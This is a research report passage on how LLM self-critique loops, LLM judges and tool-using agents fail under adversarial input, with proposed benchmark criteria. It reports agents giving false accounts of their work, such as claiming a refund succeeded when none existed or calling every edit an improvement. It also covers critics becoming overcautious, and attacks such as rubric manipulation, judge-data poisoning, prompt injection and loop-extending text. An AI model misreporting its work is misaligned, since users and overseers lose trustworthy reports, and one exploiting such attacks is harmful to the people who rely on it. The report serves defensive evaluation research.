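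| The submitted text or the judge's instructions (2025) | Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Success in 50–68% of trials on open models and 27–44% on the other two; about 15 points higher with access to the instructions |
| An answer that contains no solution (2025) | GPT-4o, Claude 4, Qwen2.5 72B and others | Judges marked it correct in up to 80–90% of cases |
| The scoring rubric (2026) | Qwen3 14B and others | Accuracy on harmlessness fell by up to 27.9%, while agreement on the validation benchmark stayed high |
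| 1% of the judge's training data (2025) | Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 7B, Llama 3 8B | The attacker's scores roughly tripled |

These rates come from different tasks and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the entry points. The rubric result poses the biggest problem for anyone who validates a critic once and then relies on it, because the altered rubrics passed the validation test and independent evaluators rated them higher than the originals.

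### From a wrong score to a wrong revision

A trial in a judge benchmark ends with the judge's score, but the effect of a wrong score in a self-critique loop depends on what the adversary wants. An adversary who wants to keep a bad draft may only need the critic to find no fault, because the loop then stops and returns the draft. Findings that judges approve answers containing no solution are therefore directly relevant to stopping decisions.

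If the aim is to change a good draft, the misled critic must write a harmful critique and the model must then follow it. Suppose a planted passage changes the critique in 60% of trials and the model follows such critiques 30% of the time. This route then changes 18% of revisions. The rate at which a model follows harmful critiques can be very low, as Ming and colleagues found for o4-mini on ARC-Challenge. But this calculation covers only the route through the critic, and if the model also reads the planted passage while revising, the passage may sway it directly.

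Judge benchmarks also give the attacker unusual control, because the attacker submits the whole response. In most self-critique loops, the model writes the draft, and outside text reaches the critic only if the draft repeats it or the critic rereads the source. The benchmarks apply best to systems that assess other people's work, such as essays, code changes or job applications, because an attacker can write the whole text under review.

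### Self-evaluation as a defence

Developers also use self-evaluation to protect against hostile text. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (July 2024), Brown, Lin and colleagues had an evaluator label requests or answers as harmful or safe, and the system refused if the evaluator found harm. The attacker could add text to a harmful request and query the whole system without limit. The table shows how often harmful answers got through when Vicuna-7B, an early open model, was both the answering model and the evaluator. For attacks that targeted both roles, it gives the result of the most successful attack in each setting.

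| What the evaluator reads | Attack on the answering model only | Attack on both | Same attack on both, evaluator switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 59% | 61% |
| Answer | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Request and answer | 3% | 49% | 57% |

Without an evaluator, the attack on the answering model succeeded 95% of the time. Adding one looked like a nearly perfect defence until the attacker took the evaluator into account. Brown and colleagues point out that even then, attacks on the defended system succeeded less than 95% of the time. But the last column shows that most of this reduction came from the attack working less well on the answering model when it also had to affect the evaluator. The evaluator itself lowered the success rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points. Hiding the user's request from the evaluator didn't help, because the attacker could get the answering model to include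 text aimed at the evaluator in its answer. GPT-4 was a much better evaluator and let through at most 10% in the attacks tested.

The four general-purpose evaluators blocked at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests, but when harmless requests carried text from an attack, GPT-4 blocked 68% of them and the other three evaluators blocked all of them. The evaluators may therefore have reacted partly to strange-looking text rather than to harm. If so, they might not block a fluent, misleading document.

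A reviewer that reads the draft as well as the request can raise fewer false alarms. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, tested this without an adversary, on translations of safe and offensive sentences. When GPT-4o-mini checked both, it blocked 75.8% of the unsafe translations and kept 97.8% of the safe ones. When it checked the request alone, it blocked about as many unsafe translations but kept only 82.9% of the safe ones. Its overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the wording of the reflection prompt.

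#### Drafts and final answers

*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, October 2025) scored drafts and final answers separately. Six models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, received 480 harmful requests. Each model drafted an answer, criticised it and wrote a final one in a single reply. The average attack success rate fell from 43.7% for drafts to 34.8% for final answers with a simple instruction to reflect, and from 53.1% to 18.6% with a structured ethical critique.

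The larger fall overstates the benefit, because the drafts in the ethical condition were worse. The models were told from the start that a critique would follow, which may have made their drafts less careful. The final answers were still about 16 points better with the structured critique. But the attacks were harmful requests, not text designed to mislead the critic, and the test included no harmless requests to reveal unnecessary refusals.

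Other tests in the study show that a more sceptical critic can lower accuracy. With a critique based on psychology, Gemma 3 27B corrected 59 wrong answers on a test of social bias but changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, often by switching to "cannot be determined". Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.9%. On TruthfulQA, the same critique led it to correct 75 wrong answers and change 25 right ones to wrong.

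### A critic inside an agent

An agent's critic may review actions that the agent can't undo. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The attacker could control parts of the user's task, the tool descriptions and results, the client software or the network connection. Across 125 scenarios and nine models, attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

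To test self-critique, Birhan and colleagues added a Reflexion-style critic to four models. Each model reviewed its record so far for signs of manipulation, gave a safe or unsafe verdict with a short reason, and read that reflection before its next action. In the main comparison, the average success rate across six types of attack fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. Running each condition four times gave a better estimate of the uncertainty.

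| Model | No critic | With critic | Change in points (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 59.2% | −8.3 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.7% | 80.8% | −0.8 ± 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.7% | 95.0% | −1.7 ± 1.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.8% | 91.7% | +0.8 ± 3.2 |

Only Sonnet clearly improved, by an average of two or three of the 30 scenarios in each run. The critics may have noticed more attacks than this small effect suggests, because an agent that carried out the attacker's action and then objected still counted as manipulated. One of the six attack types was also invisible to the model and always succeeded, so no critic could have helped in a sixth of the trials.

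Attack success is the only outcome in the comparison. Without counts of the critic's warnings, its false alarms and the legitimate tasks completed, we can't tell whether Sonnet recognised more attacks or just became more reluctant to act.

Checking content before the agent read it worked much better. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the user's task, the tool descriptions and the tool results. On the same six attack types, screening lowered the average attack success rate from 82.5% to 45.0%. The experiment used one run per scenario and again did not measure false alarms, but the gap is large. Screening had the advantage of coming earlier, and the screening model was also separate from the agent and judged one item at a time.

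Reviewing in a separate context may help even when the same model does the reviewing. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested defences against planted facts, preferences and instructions. The effect of reflection within the affected conversation ranged from a 45% reduction in the planted content's influence to a 14% increase, which occurred in Claude Sonnet 4. Verification in a fresh context reduced that influence by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%).

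### Errors that the model and its critic share

A fresh context removes planted text from the critic's view, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or how it reads an image. In *Verification Mirage* (May 2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues examined this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judging model had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors from others would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

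Tsui found that models corrected planted errors more readily when the text appeared to come from someone else. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that this remedy is limited, because their models favoured their own errors even without knowing whose they were. Even when the model had to solve the problem again without seeing the original answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a five-round loop, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted, and at most 5.9% were corrected. These rates probably overstate the problem for models in general, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general ones.

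Repeated checks help only if they miss different errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* (July 2026) models this by giving each error its own probability α that the verifier accepts it. An error survives *k* checks with probability αᵏ, so the overall survival rate is the average of αᵏ over errors. Suppose a critic misses 20% of errors. If every error has a 20% chance of being missed in each check, only 0.8% of errors survive three checks. If the critic always misses the same 20% of errors and always catches the rest, 20% still survive.

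The distribution of α depends on the source of the errors, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* concludes that a critic needs to be tested on mistakes from the model it will review. Testing it on artificial errors or another model's mistakes could make it look better than it is. Errors can also become harder to catch as the answering model improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 answering models with 15 verifiers and found that verifiers missed more of the errors made by stronger models, whose solutions contained fewer obvious faults such as self-contradictions.

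A blind spot shared by the drafting model and the critic helps an adversary, because a false claim that gets past the first is more likely to get past the second. Using several different models reduces this risk. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), one type of attack on judges succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. A committee can combine its members' verdicts into a score, but a self-critique loop has to turn their critiques into one revision, and the model that writes the revision may still have the original blind spot.

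## Misleading evidence, memory and stopping over several rounds

A critic that shares the drafting model's blind spots may still catch an error if it can consult an external tool, such as a search engine, database or calculator. But the tool's output, true or false, usually stays in the text the model reads in later rounds.

Suppose an agent reviewing a loan application writes a plan, looks up the applicant's credit record and reads the result before planning the next step. If the agent keeps its full history, as Self-Refine does, a false result in round one can affect round three because the agent still reads both the result and the plans it based on it. Deleting the result would leave those plans in place. In Reflexion, a false claim can also survive in a stored lesson after the record of the attempt is gone.

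### Faithful, absent and misleading tool results

Comparing good tool results with bad ones shows that bad ones do harm, but not whether the agent would have done better with no results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (June 2026) added a condition without evidence. Their agent could search a small Wikipedia-like collection, look up passages and give an answer, in at most eight steps. Only the returned text changed between conditions, while the prompt, permitted actions and model settings stayed the same. In the misleading condition, the software returned paragraphs from other pages in the question's collection instead of the ones the agent had requested. In the condition without evidence, the agent went through the same loop but had to rely on its own knowledge.

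The HotpotQA scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Task | Model | Faithful results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
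| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Every model did worse with misleading results than with none. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on HotpotQA without evidence but only 2.8 with misleading evidence, so it evidently did not answer from its own knowledge when the evidence was misleading. A better search tool raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with faithful results to 54.9 but left the other two scores almost unchanged. When the misleading text came from pages on closely related topics, a more realistic search failure, the model scored 9.5.

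The agents may have scored this low without adopting false answers. With misleading results, GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, so many runs probably ended while the agent was still looking for useful evidence. On FEVER, even random guessing among the few possible labels would score far above 3.1%. The agents must often have given no verdict, or perhaps said that the evidence was insufficient, which would be a sensible response to irrelevant paragraphs. The misleading paragraphs also favoured no particular answer, so they were more like noise than an attempt to steer the agents.

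The calculator test comes closer to steering. The software shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong number whenever the model repeated a calculation, so rechecking with the calculator would not have revealed the error. The model solved 14% of the problems with this calculator and 52% without calculator results. But the test covered only one small model and 100 problems.

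### When one false source is enough

Misleading evidence did much less damage when it stopped early. When the first search returned a misleading page but later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below the 44.8 it scored when every search returned faithful results.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found the opposite with stronger models. They generated four fictional worlds containing 15,476 articles and removed the questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory. The agents could search and read almost without limit. The adversarial runs placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left the true ones available. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a small sample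 from one world, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

The content of the misleading text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the first page was about something else, so the agent still had a reason to keep looking. Shah and Ozgur's false article made detailed claims that contradicted the right answer, and an agent that believed them had no reason to search further. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the article and 6.61 with it, and the models remained confident in their answers. An irrelevant article in the same position would be a useful control, and it would also help to count how many wrong answers came from the false article.

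Models may also differ in how they respond to one bad result. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o mostly withstood one corrupted result but collapsed when the corruption continued. The Qwen finding is hard to reconcile with the model's recovery to 39.1, unless the two tests used different kinds of misleading text.

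### How much each round corrects

An attack success rate measured at the end of a loop does not show in which rounds the correction happened. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, measured this with GPT-5.1 on 112 tasks in 16 fields, such as assessing a financial product. The attacker could write only the material under review, and the agent's tools held trustworthy evidence against the attacker's preferred conclusion. The experiment used three existing kinds of attack and four feedback designs. The first design was ReAct, in which the agent plans, acts and reads the result. The other three extended ReAct with Self-Refine's self-critique, Reflexion's written reflections and CRITIC's independent sources, respectively.

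The first round corrected 46.0% of the runs in which the agent's plan pointed in the attacker's direction. The second corrected 12.8% of the runs still uncorrected, and the third corrected 7.1% of those left after the second. Out of 100 such runs, about 54 would remain uncorrected after the first round, 47 after the second and 44 after the third, which agrees with the final attack success rate of 43.5%. The first round therefore made about four fifths of the corrections.

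#### Are the survivors just harder cases?

These falling rates don't prove that later rounds are less effective. The first round may have removed the easy cases and left the hard ones. Suppose that 48 of 100 adversarial directions are easy and 52 are hard, and that each round corrects 90% of the easy ones still uncorrected and 6% of the hard ones. The correction rates would then be about 46%, 13.5% and 7%, almost exactly the observed figures, even though every round is equally effective.

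Zang and colleagues tested this objection with three interventions. The first, suppression, forced the attacker's direction to stay in the plan for one round and let the other rounds run normally. Suppressing correction raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points when done in the first round, 9.0 in the second and 3.8 in the third.

The order of these effects is weaker evidence than it appears, because later rounds make fewer corrections. The third round corrects only about 3 of the original 100 directions, so suppressing it could hardly have had a large effect. The size of the first effect is more informative. If every round worked equally well, the second and third rounds would catch most of the easy cases the first had missed. In the invented example, suppressing any single round would raise the final rate by only about 3 points. The actual increase of 29.9 points means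 later rounds made up for only about a third of the lost corrections. However, forcing the attacker's direction into the plan also gave later rounds an extra text supporting that direction, which may account for some of the increase.

In the second intervention, cleaning, the experimenters replaced the attacker's direction with a corrected one. Cleaning in the first round lowered the final rate by 13.7 points, more than cleaning in later rounds did. Nearly 30% of runs still ended where the attacker wanted, although none of them had an adversarial plan at the end of round one. The attacker's material was still in the context and evidently caused many plans to revert. The objection may be partly right, since some cases seem hard to correct permanently at any stage.

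The third intervention changed when the adversarial material arrived. The final attack success rate was 43.5% when it arrived before planning, 38.7% after one round, 34.4% after two and 29.9% after three. Every condition had the same tasks and the same number of feedback rounds after the material arrived. This is the clearest evidence against the objection, because no earlier round had filtered the cases. The agent was also most vulnerable before it had formed a plan of its own.

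Another experiment varied only the first plan, keeping the adversarial material, first observation and feedback design the same. The attack succeeded in 6.0% of runs when the plan opposed the attacker's direction, 17.3% when it was neutral and 45.1% when it leaned mildly towards it. Across these conditions, the share corrected in the first round fell from 89.5% to 69.0% to 44.2%. The first plan therefore strongly affected how well the same feedback worked.

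### What stays in the history

If early text has lasting influence because the agent keeps rereading it, removing that text should make attacks less successful. Zang and colleagues compared three versions of the history. Attacks succeeded in 43.5% of runs when the agent saw the full history, and in 30.7% when it saw only the task and the previous round. The rate was lowest, at 27.2%, when they kept the whole history but used neutral text in place of the earlier plans and feedback that supported the attacker's direction. The length of the history therefore seems to matter less than how much it supports that direction. To use this method as a defence, a real system would first have to recognise which passages to replace.

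Shortening the history can also have drawbacks. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied logic puzzles with no adversary. In each puzzle, a model fills in a grid, and a solver then identifies some of the wrong cells and gives their correct values. Over ten rounds, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. But they became less likely to accept the solver's corrections, and eventually repaired fewer than 10% of the wrong cells that the solver had not identified.

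Choi and colleagues then repeated each round with only the problem, the latest answer and the latest feedback. The full history helped the models keep correct cells, but it made two of the three worse at finding further corrections. Choi and colleagues suggest that models tend to copy what they have already written. Copying would preserve both correct and wrong content, which fits the stability of the puzzle answers and the persistence of adversarial plans. Cutting the history to limit an attacker's influence may therefore raise the neutral cave rate, so a test of this defence would need to measure both.

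An error in the latest answer may matter more than errors in earlier ones. In another method, a program corrected the faulty passage in the model's last answer, removed the text that depended on it, and had the model continue from there. The program used feedback from a model that had access to the right answer. The table shows cumulative accuracy on GPQA after nine rounds.

| Model | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer, full history kept | Edited answer, model continues from it |
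|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain came from editing the answer, even when the old conversation stayed in the context. For Gemma, dropping the history and continuing from the edit added less than 2 points. The models were small and received accurate feedback, so the result may not hold for a strong agent under attack.

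### Whether the counterevidence arrives

An agent can correct a false claim more easily if it sees evidence against it. Zang and colleagues varied how much of this evidence reached the agent. Attacks succeeded in 58.8% of runs when the tool results contained no counterevidence, 43.5% when the agent searched as it normally would, and 18.3% when the tool results included all the relevant counterevidence.

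The agent's own searches thus achieved only about 38% of the reduction that complete evidence did. The models in *Synthetic Web* could also have found true articles, but they seldom searched more when a false one appeared. Access to good sources is evidently not enough if an agent already leans towards the wrong conclusion when it decides what to look up. Even complete counterevidence does not always change the agent's conclusion, as the remaining 18.3% shows.

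### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent can express doubt about its evidence and still follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that when tool results were harmful, models often wrote more and sounded less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B, more hedging in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. A benchmark that scored expressions of doubt as resistance would therefore give misleading results for this model.

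A simple statistical classifier predicted which runs would fail from early signs such as word overlap between the question and the first tool result. Its AUC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For runs in which only the first search was misleading, however, the AUC for Qwen fell to 0.52, so a misleading first result did not decide the outcome when good evidence followed.

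Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only a little. Another defence, which repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent, sometimes helped Qwen but harmed Llama. When most tool results were corrupted, this defence rejected nearly all the bad ones for Qwen and let none through by mistake, but the final answers improved only modestly.

This is because an agent that rejects every misleading result has to answer from its own knowledge. Judging by the condition without evidence, even a perfect filter would bring Qwen2.5-7B only to about 22 on HotpotQA, and Llama to about 3. To score higher, the agent needs another source of evidence. The model's own knowledge also affects how to score a defence, because a perfect filter can appear useless with a model that knows little about the subject.

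The software around the model also has to act on a critic's warnings. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, found that making the same critic's warnings halt the agent cut attack success from 48.3% to 10.8%. Experiments should therefore record separately whether the critic objected and what the system did next. Otherwise, a critic that misses an attack looks the same as one whose warning the system ignores.

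### Deciding when to stop

A loop can also stop too early or too late. *Done, But Not Sure*, a May 2026 study of agents in simulated physical environments, distinguishes between reporting success too early and carrying on after reaching the goal. In that study, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four runs.

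False reports of success are common even without an adversary. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical error, the model told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. False claims of success accounted for 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated user in the telecom tasks could also check the state of the system, which may have kept false claims rare, but telecom was the only one of the three fields that allowed this, and its tasks differed in other ways too.

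These percentages count only failed runs, so a model that fails less often can give users fewer false claims of success even if such claims make up a larger share of its failures. About 6% of all runs ended in a false claim of success.

Asking another model to read the record and judge whether the task was complete had limited success, with a best AUC of 0.65 across five judge models and several prompts. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, which appear in both false and true reports. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

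Current models still differ widely in this respect. In *ICLWorld* (2026), published in November, GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and declared the task done in 24%, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave up in 44% and declared it done in 56%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a September test of robot control through code, Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of 20 failed attempts, compared with 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 for two systems using Opus models. Many of the other attempts ended without any report, so not all of them were false claims of success.

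#### Mistaking stagnation for progress

A loop that runs for many rounds also needs a way to decide which changes to keep. In July, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an unnamed frontier model edit a website to increase sign-ups. After each change, a simulator that the model could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change: the agent's own report, a stronger model's judgment after reading the files and edits, and the simulator's count. Each condition had three runs of six rounds.

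The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. When the loop relied on the agent's reports, it kept every change. Average sign-ups peaked at 95.0 and ended at 76.7, a drop of 19%. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three lowered them to 91.

The stronger judge was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted made the site worse, and it rejected three of the eight that made it better. Its runs peaked at an average of 100.0 and ended at 86.7, while the loop that used the simulator's count ended at 113.0. That loop kept only changes that raised the count, so its result could not fall. Telling the agent only whether its change had passed, without the numbers, gave a similar final result of 110.0.

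Park and Choi also gave the judge a task with visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and a fixed number of steps. The judge accepted no unproductive changes on this task. They conclude that it failed on the first task because it lacked information rather than ability. The difference in results supports this conclusion, but the first task was somewhat artificial. The judge had to predict the preferences of simulated visitors, so sensible advice about real websites could be wrong under the simulator's rules. The samples are also very small.

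An outside measure helps only if it counts the right things. The simulator rewarded removing an email verification step, but the judge's objection was that this would only produce more unverified accounts. An adversary who could influence such a measure would control which changes the loop kept.

### Content that keeps a loop running

An adversary who wants to raise the cost of a task may not care about the answer. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) tested such an attack on eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, across 60 tasks. The adversary could write only to outside material that the agent read, such as a web page or document, and could not see the agent's record as it worked. The adversary's text made the agent less likely to conclude that it had finished.

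Agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps with texts the experimenters wrote in advance as they did without the added content. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o mini. Texts adapted to the model and task raised the average to 3.57 times, and the largest increase was 25 times. Agents tended to resist better on tasks with a checkable end point, such as mathematics, than on open-ended research, where they can nearly always look for one more source.

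The interruption itself may have caused some of the extra steps. The baseline runs contained no added text, and von Recum and colleagues found that even a correct inserted step could make one model's reasoning several times longer. Inserting a harmless passage in the same place would show how much of the increase came from the adversarial content. The agents also used simulated tools, which made conditions easier to compare, but the size of the effect with real websites remains unknown.

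Limiting the number of rounds caps this cost, but it can end a run before the agent has corrected a mistake. It also does not ensure that the last answer is the best one. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose and fell from round to round under repeated criticism.

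## Criteria for a benchmark of the reflection step

Researchers have tested self-critique loops in such different ways that readers can rarely compare the results. A shared benchmark would help only if it avoided the faults that made earlier figures hard to interpret. The nine criteria below are this report's proposal, not an established standard.

1. Fix the original input and the draft, and change one entry point only.
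2. Run five matched conditions on each draft: no revision, a neutral re-ask, a true critique, a false critique and irrelevant text.
3. Report caves, corrections and targeted steering together.
4. State what the attacker can write to, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets, and include attackers who adapt.
5. Allow full replies and take repeated samples.
6. Score every round, and score noticing a problem separately from acting on it.
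7. Use ground truth that doesn't depend on the critic under test, and remove questions with several defensible answers.
8. Include tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them.
9. Check whether models recognise the test.

### MIST, the nearest template

MIST is the existing benchmark closest to this design. Sun, Chow and colleagues introduced it in August 2026 in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. It has 1,000 questions, 800 adapted from existing tests and 200 newly written. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in the text added to it. The clean version adds nothing. The misleading version adds text that points to a plausible wrong answer, and the correct version adds similar text that points to the right one. The irrelevant version adds text of similar length and style that doesn't help with the answer. The added text imitates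 nine kinds of source, including answer keys, search results and a user's stated belief.

The main measure, SC2W, is the share of questions a model gets right in the clean version that it then gets wrong in the misleading one. The table shows six of the 23 models, with accuracy in the first four numeric columns.

| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
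| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |

The five commercial models score within a few points of one another in every version except the misleading one, where they differ by almost 30 points. Across all 23 models, misleading text lowers accuracy by 17.1 points on average.

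SC2W probably includes some answers that would have changed without the misleading text. Llama 3.2 3B kept 68.5% of its right answers when given misleading text, which amounts to 47.6% of all questions. But it scored 54.4%, so it must also have correctly answered about 22% of the questions it got wrong in the clean version. Text arguing for a wrong answer is unlikely to have caused these corrections, which suggests that many of the model's answers vary from run to run. The nearly equal scores for the clean and irrelevant versions don't rule this out, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Asking each clean question twice would measure the variation.

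MIST also has the model answer each version from scratch, with no draft to revise, so SC2W measures how much the added text influences a first answer. To test the reflection step, an experimenter could save the model's answer to the clean version and then deliver the same added text as a critique, a user's reply or a tool result.

### One change at a time

When a test changes two variables at once, its results don't show which one changed the model's answer. Waqas and colleagues' comparison of false claims from users and tools had this problem because the two sources made different claims in different situations.

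Earlier systems in which agents revise their own written instructions each used their own rules for revising and selecting them, so comparing the systems couldn't isolate the effect of the feedback. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem. In 14 combinations of model and test, it started from the same instructions and varied only whether the model saw its successes, its failures or both. A revised version won on the validation questions in 11 combinations, and every winning revision came from a run that included failures.

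An experimenter testing a self-critique loop has to hold both the question and the draft fixed, because a critique that is true of one draft can be false of another, including a later revision. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of code repair, therefore varies whether feedback stays attached to the version of the program it describes.

The matched conditions each rule out a different explanation for a changed answer. Scoring the unrevised draft gives a baseline. The neutral re-ask shows how much the answer changes through ordinary revision, and the irrelevant text shows how much it changes through distraction. Tests of tools also need a condition without evidence, like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

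The true critique shows whether the model responds to criticism at all. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) used true corrections this way when testing how models recover from errors in stored notes. When the model could still consult the original source, true corrections succeeded almost every time, so its failures after false corrections came from following the false claim. When the notes had lost the source, the model recovered after neither kind of correction because it lacked the information, although the result looks like a failure to resist false corrections.

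True and false critiques also have to match in length, tone and apparent authority. Otherwise a detailed false critique might influence the model more than a short true one simply because it is longer. When the draft is correct, the true critique confirms the answer and explains why it is correct.

### Rewarding judgement instead of stubbornness

A model can earn a high resistance score by ignoring everyone, which is an obvious objection to any such score. Sun and colleagues produced nearly this result by training Llama 3.2 3B only on cases where the added text was misleading.

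| Llama 3.2 3B | Clean | Misleading | Correct | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Trained on misleading cases only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| Trained on all four versions equally | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

Training on misleading cases succeeded as measured by SC2W, but afterwards the model scored 14.5 points lower with text that supported the right answer than with no added text. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever the text suggested, which is worse than ignoring it. The same training had little of this effect on Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct text fell only from 98.1% to 95.4%. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a defence without this side effect in one model will also lack it in another.

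The benchmark needs to separately report the cave rate after false critiques, the correction rate after true ones, and targeted steering, because a single combined score would hide the trade-off between resisting false critiques and accepting true ones.

### Attackers who adapt

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, distinguishes attackers who use a fixed attack, attackers who revise their text after seeing how the system responds, and attackers who know the defence and plan around it. The last two can overlap, but a test with one kind of attacker is weak evidence about the others. *PIPETTE* also requires the agent to complete the user's task during an attack, so an agent can't pass by refusing to work.

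An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how many tries it gets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6 Terra and tested it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more robust. Its prompt injections succeeded on 2.9% of tasks with one try and 7.3% within ten. If every try had an independent 2.9% chance, they would have succeeded on about 25% of tasks within ten tries (1 − 0.971¹⁰). The actual figure is much lower, so some tasks must be far more vulnerable than others, and the experimenter has to measure success within ten tries instead of calculating it from the one-try rate.

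Adapting the attacker to its target mattered even more. Against Terra, the attacking model at first succeeded within ten tries 6.1% of the time, and further training against Terra raised that to 45.0%. A benchmark that stopped before this training would have measured the attacker's preparation as much as Terra's resistance. These attacks targeted agents through outside text, and nobody has published comparable figures for critiques.

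A benchmark should first run a fixed set of critiques, then give an adaptive attacker a stated number of tries on separate practice questions before the final test. If the attacker practised on the test questions, the benchmark would instead measure what it can achieve with repeated access to one case, which is also useful to know.

### Unfinished replies, noise and later rounds

A short limit on reply length can distort the measured rates at which a model abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens in Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7% of right answers in the few replies that were cut off, compared with 12.4% in complete replies. Harder questions may explain some of this gap, but an unfinished reply is poor evidence of what the model would have decided.

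A cut-off critique can do more damage, because software may treat a missing verdict as approval. In the first run of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a service limit cut off one reviewer's reviews on 29% of problems, and the software counted the resulting empty reviews as acceptances. The researchers discarded those results and shortened the reviewer's input, but one of the three reviewers still gave unreadable verdicts on 16% of problems. A benchmark of critics should count empty reviews and unreadable verdicts as missing.

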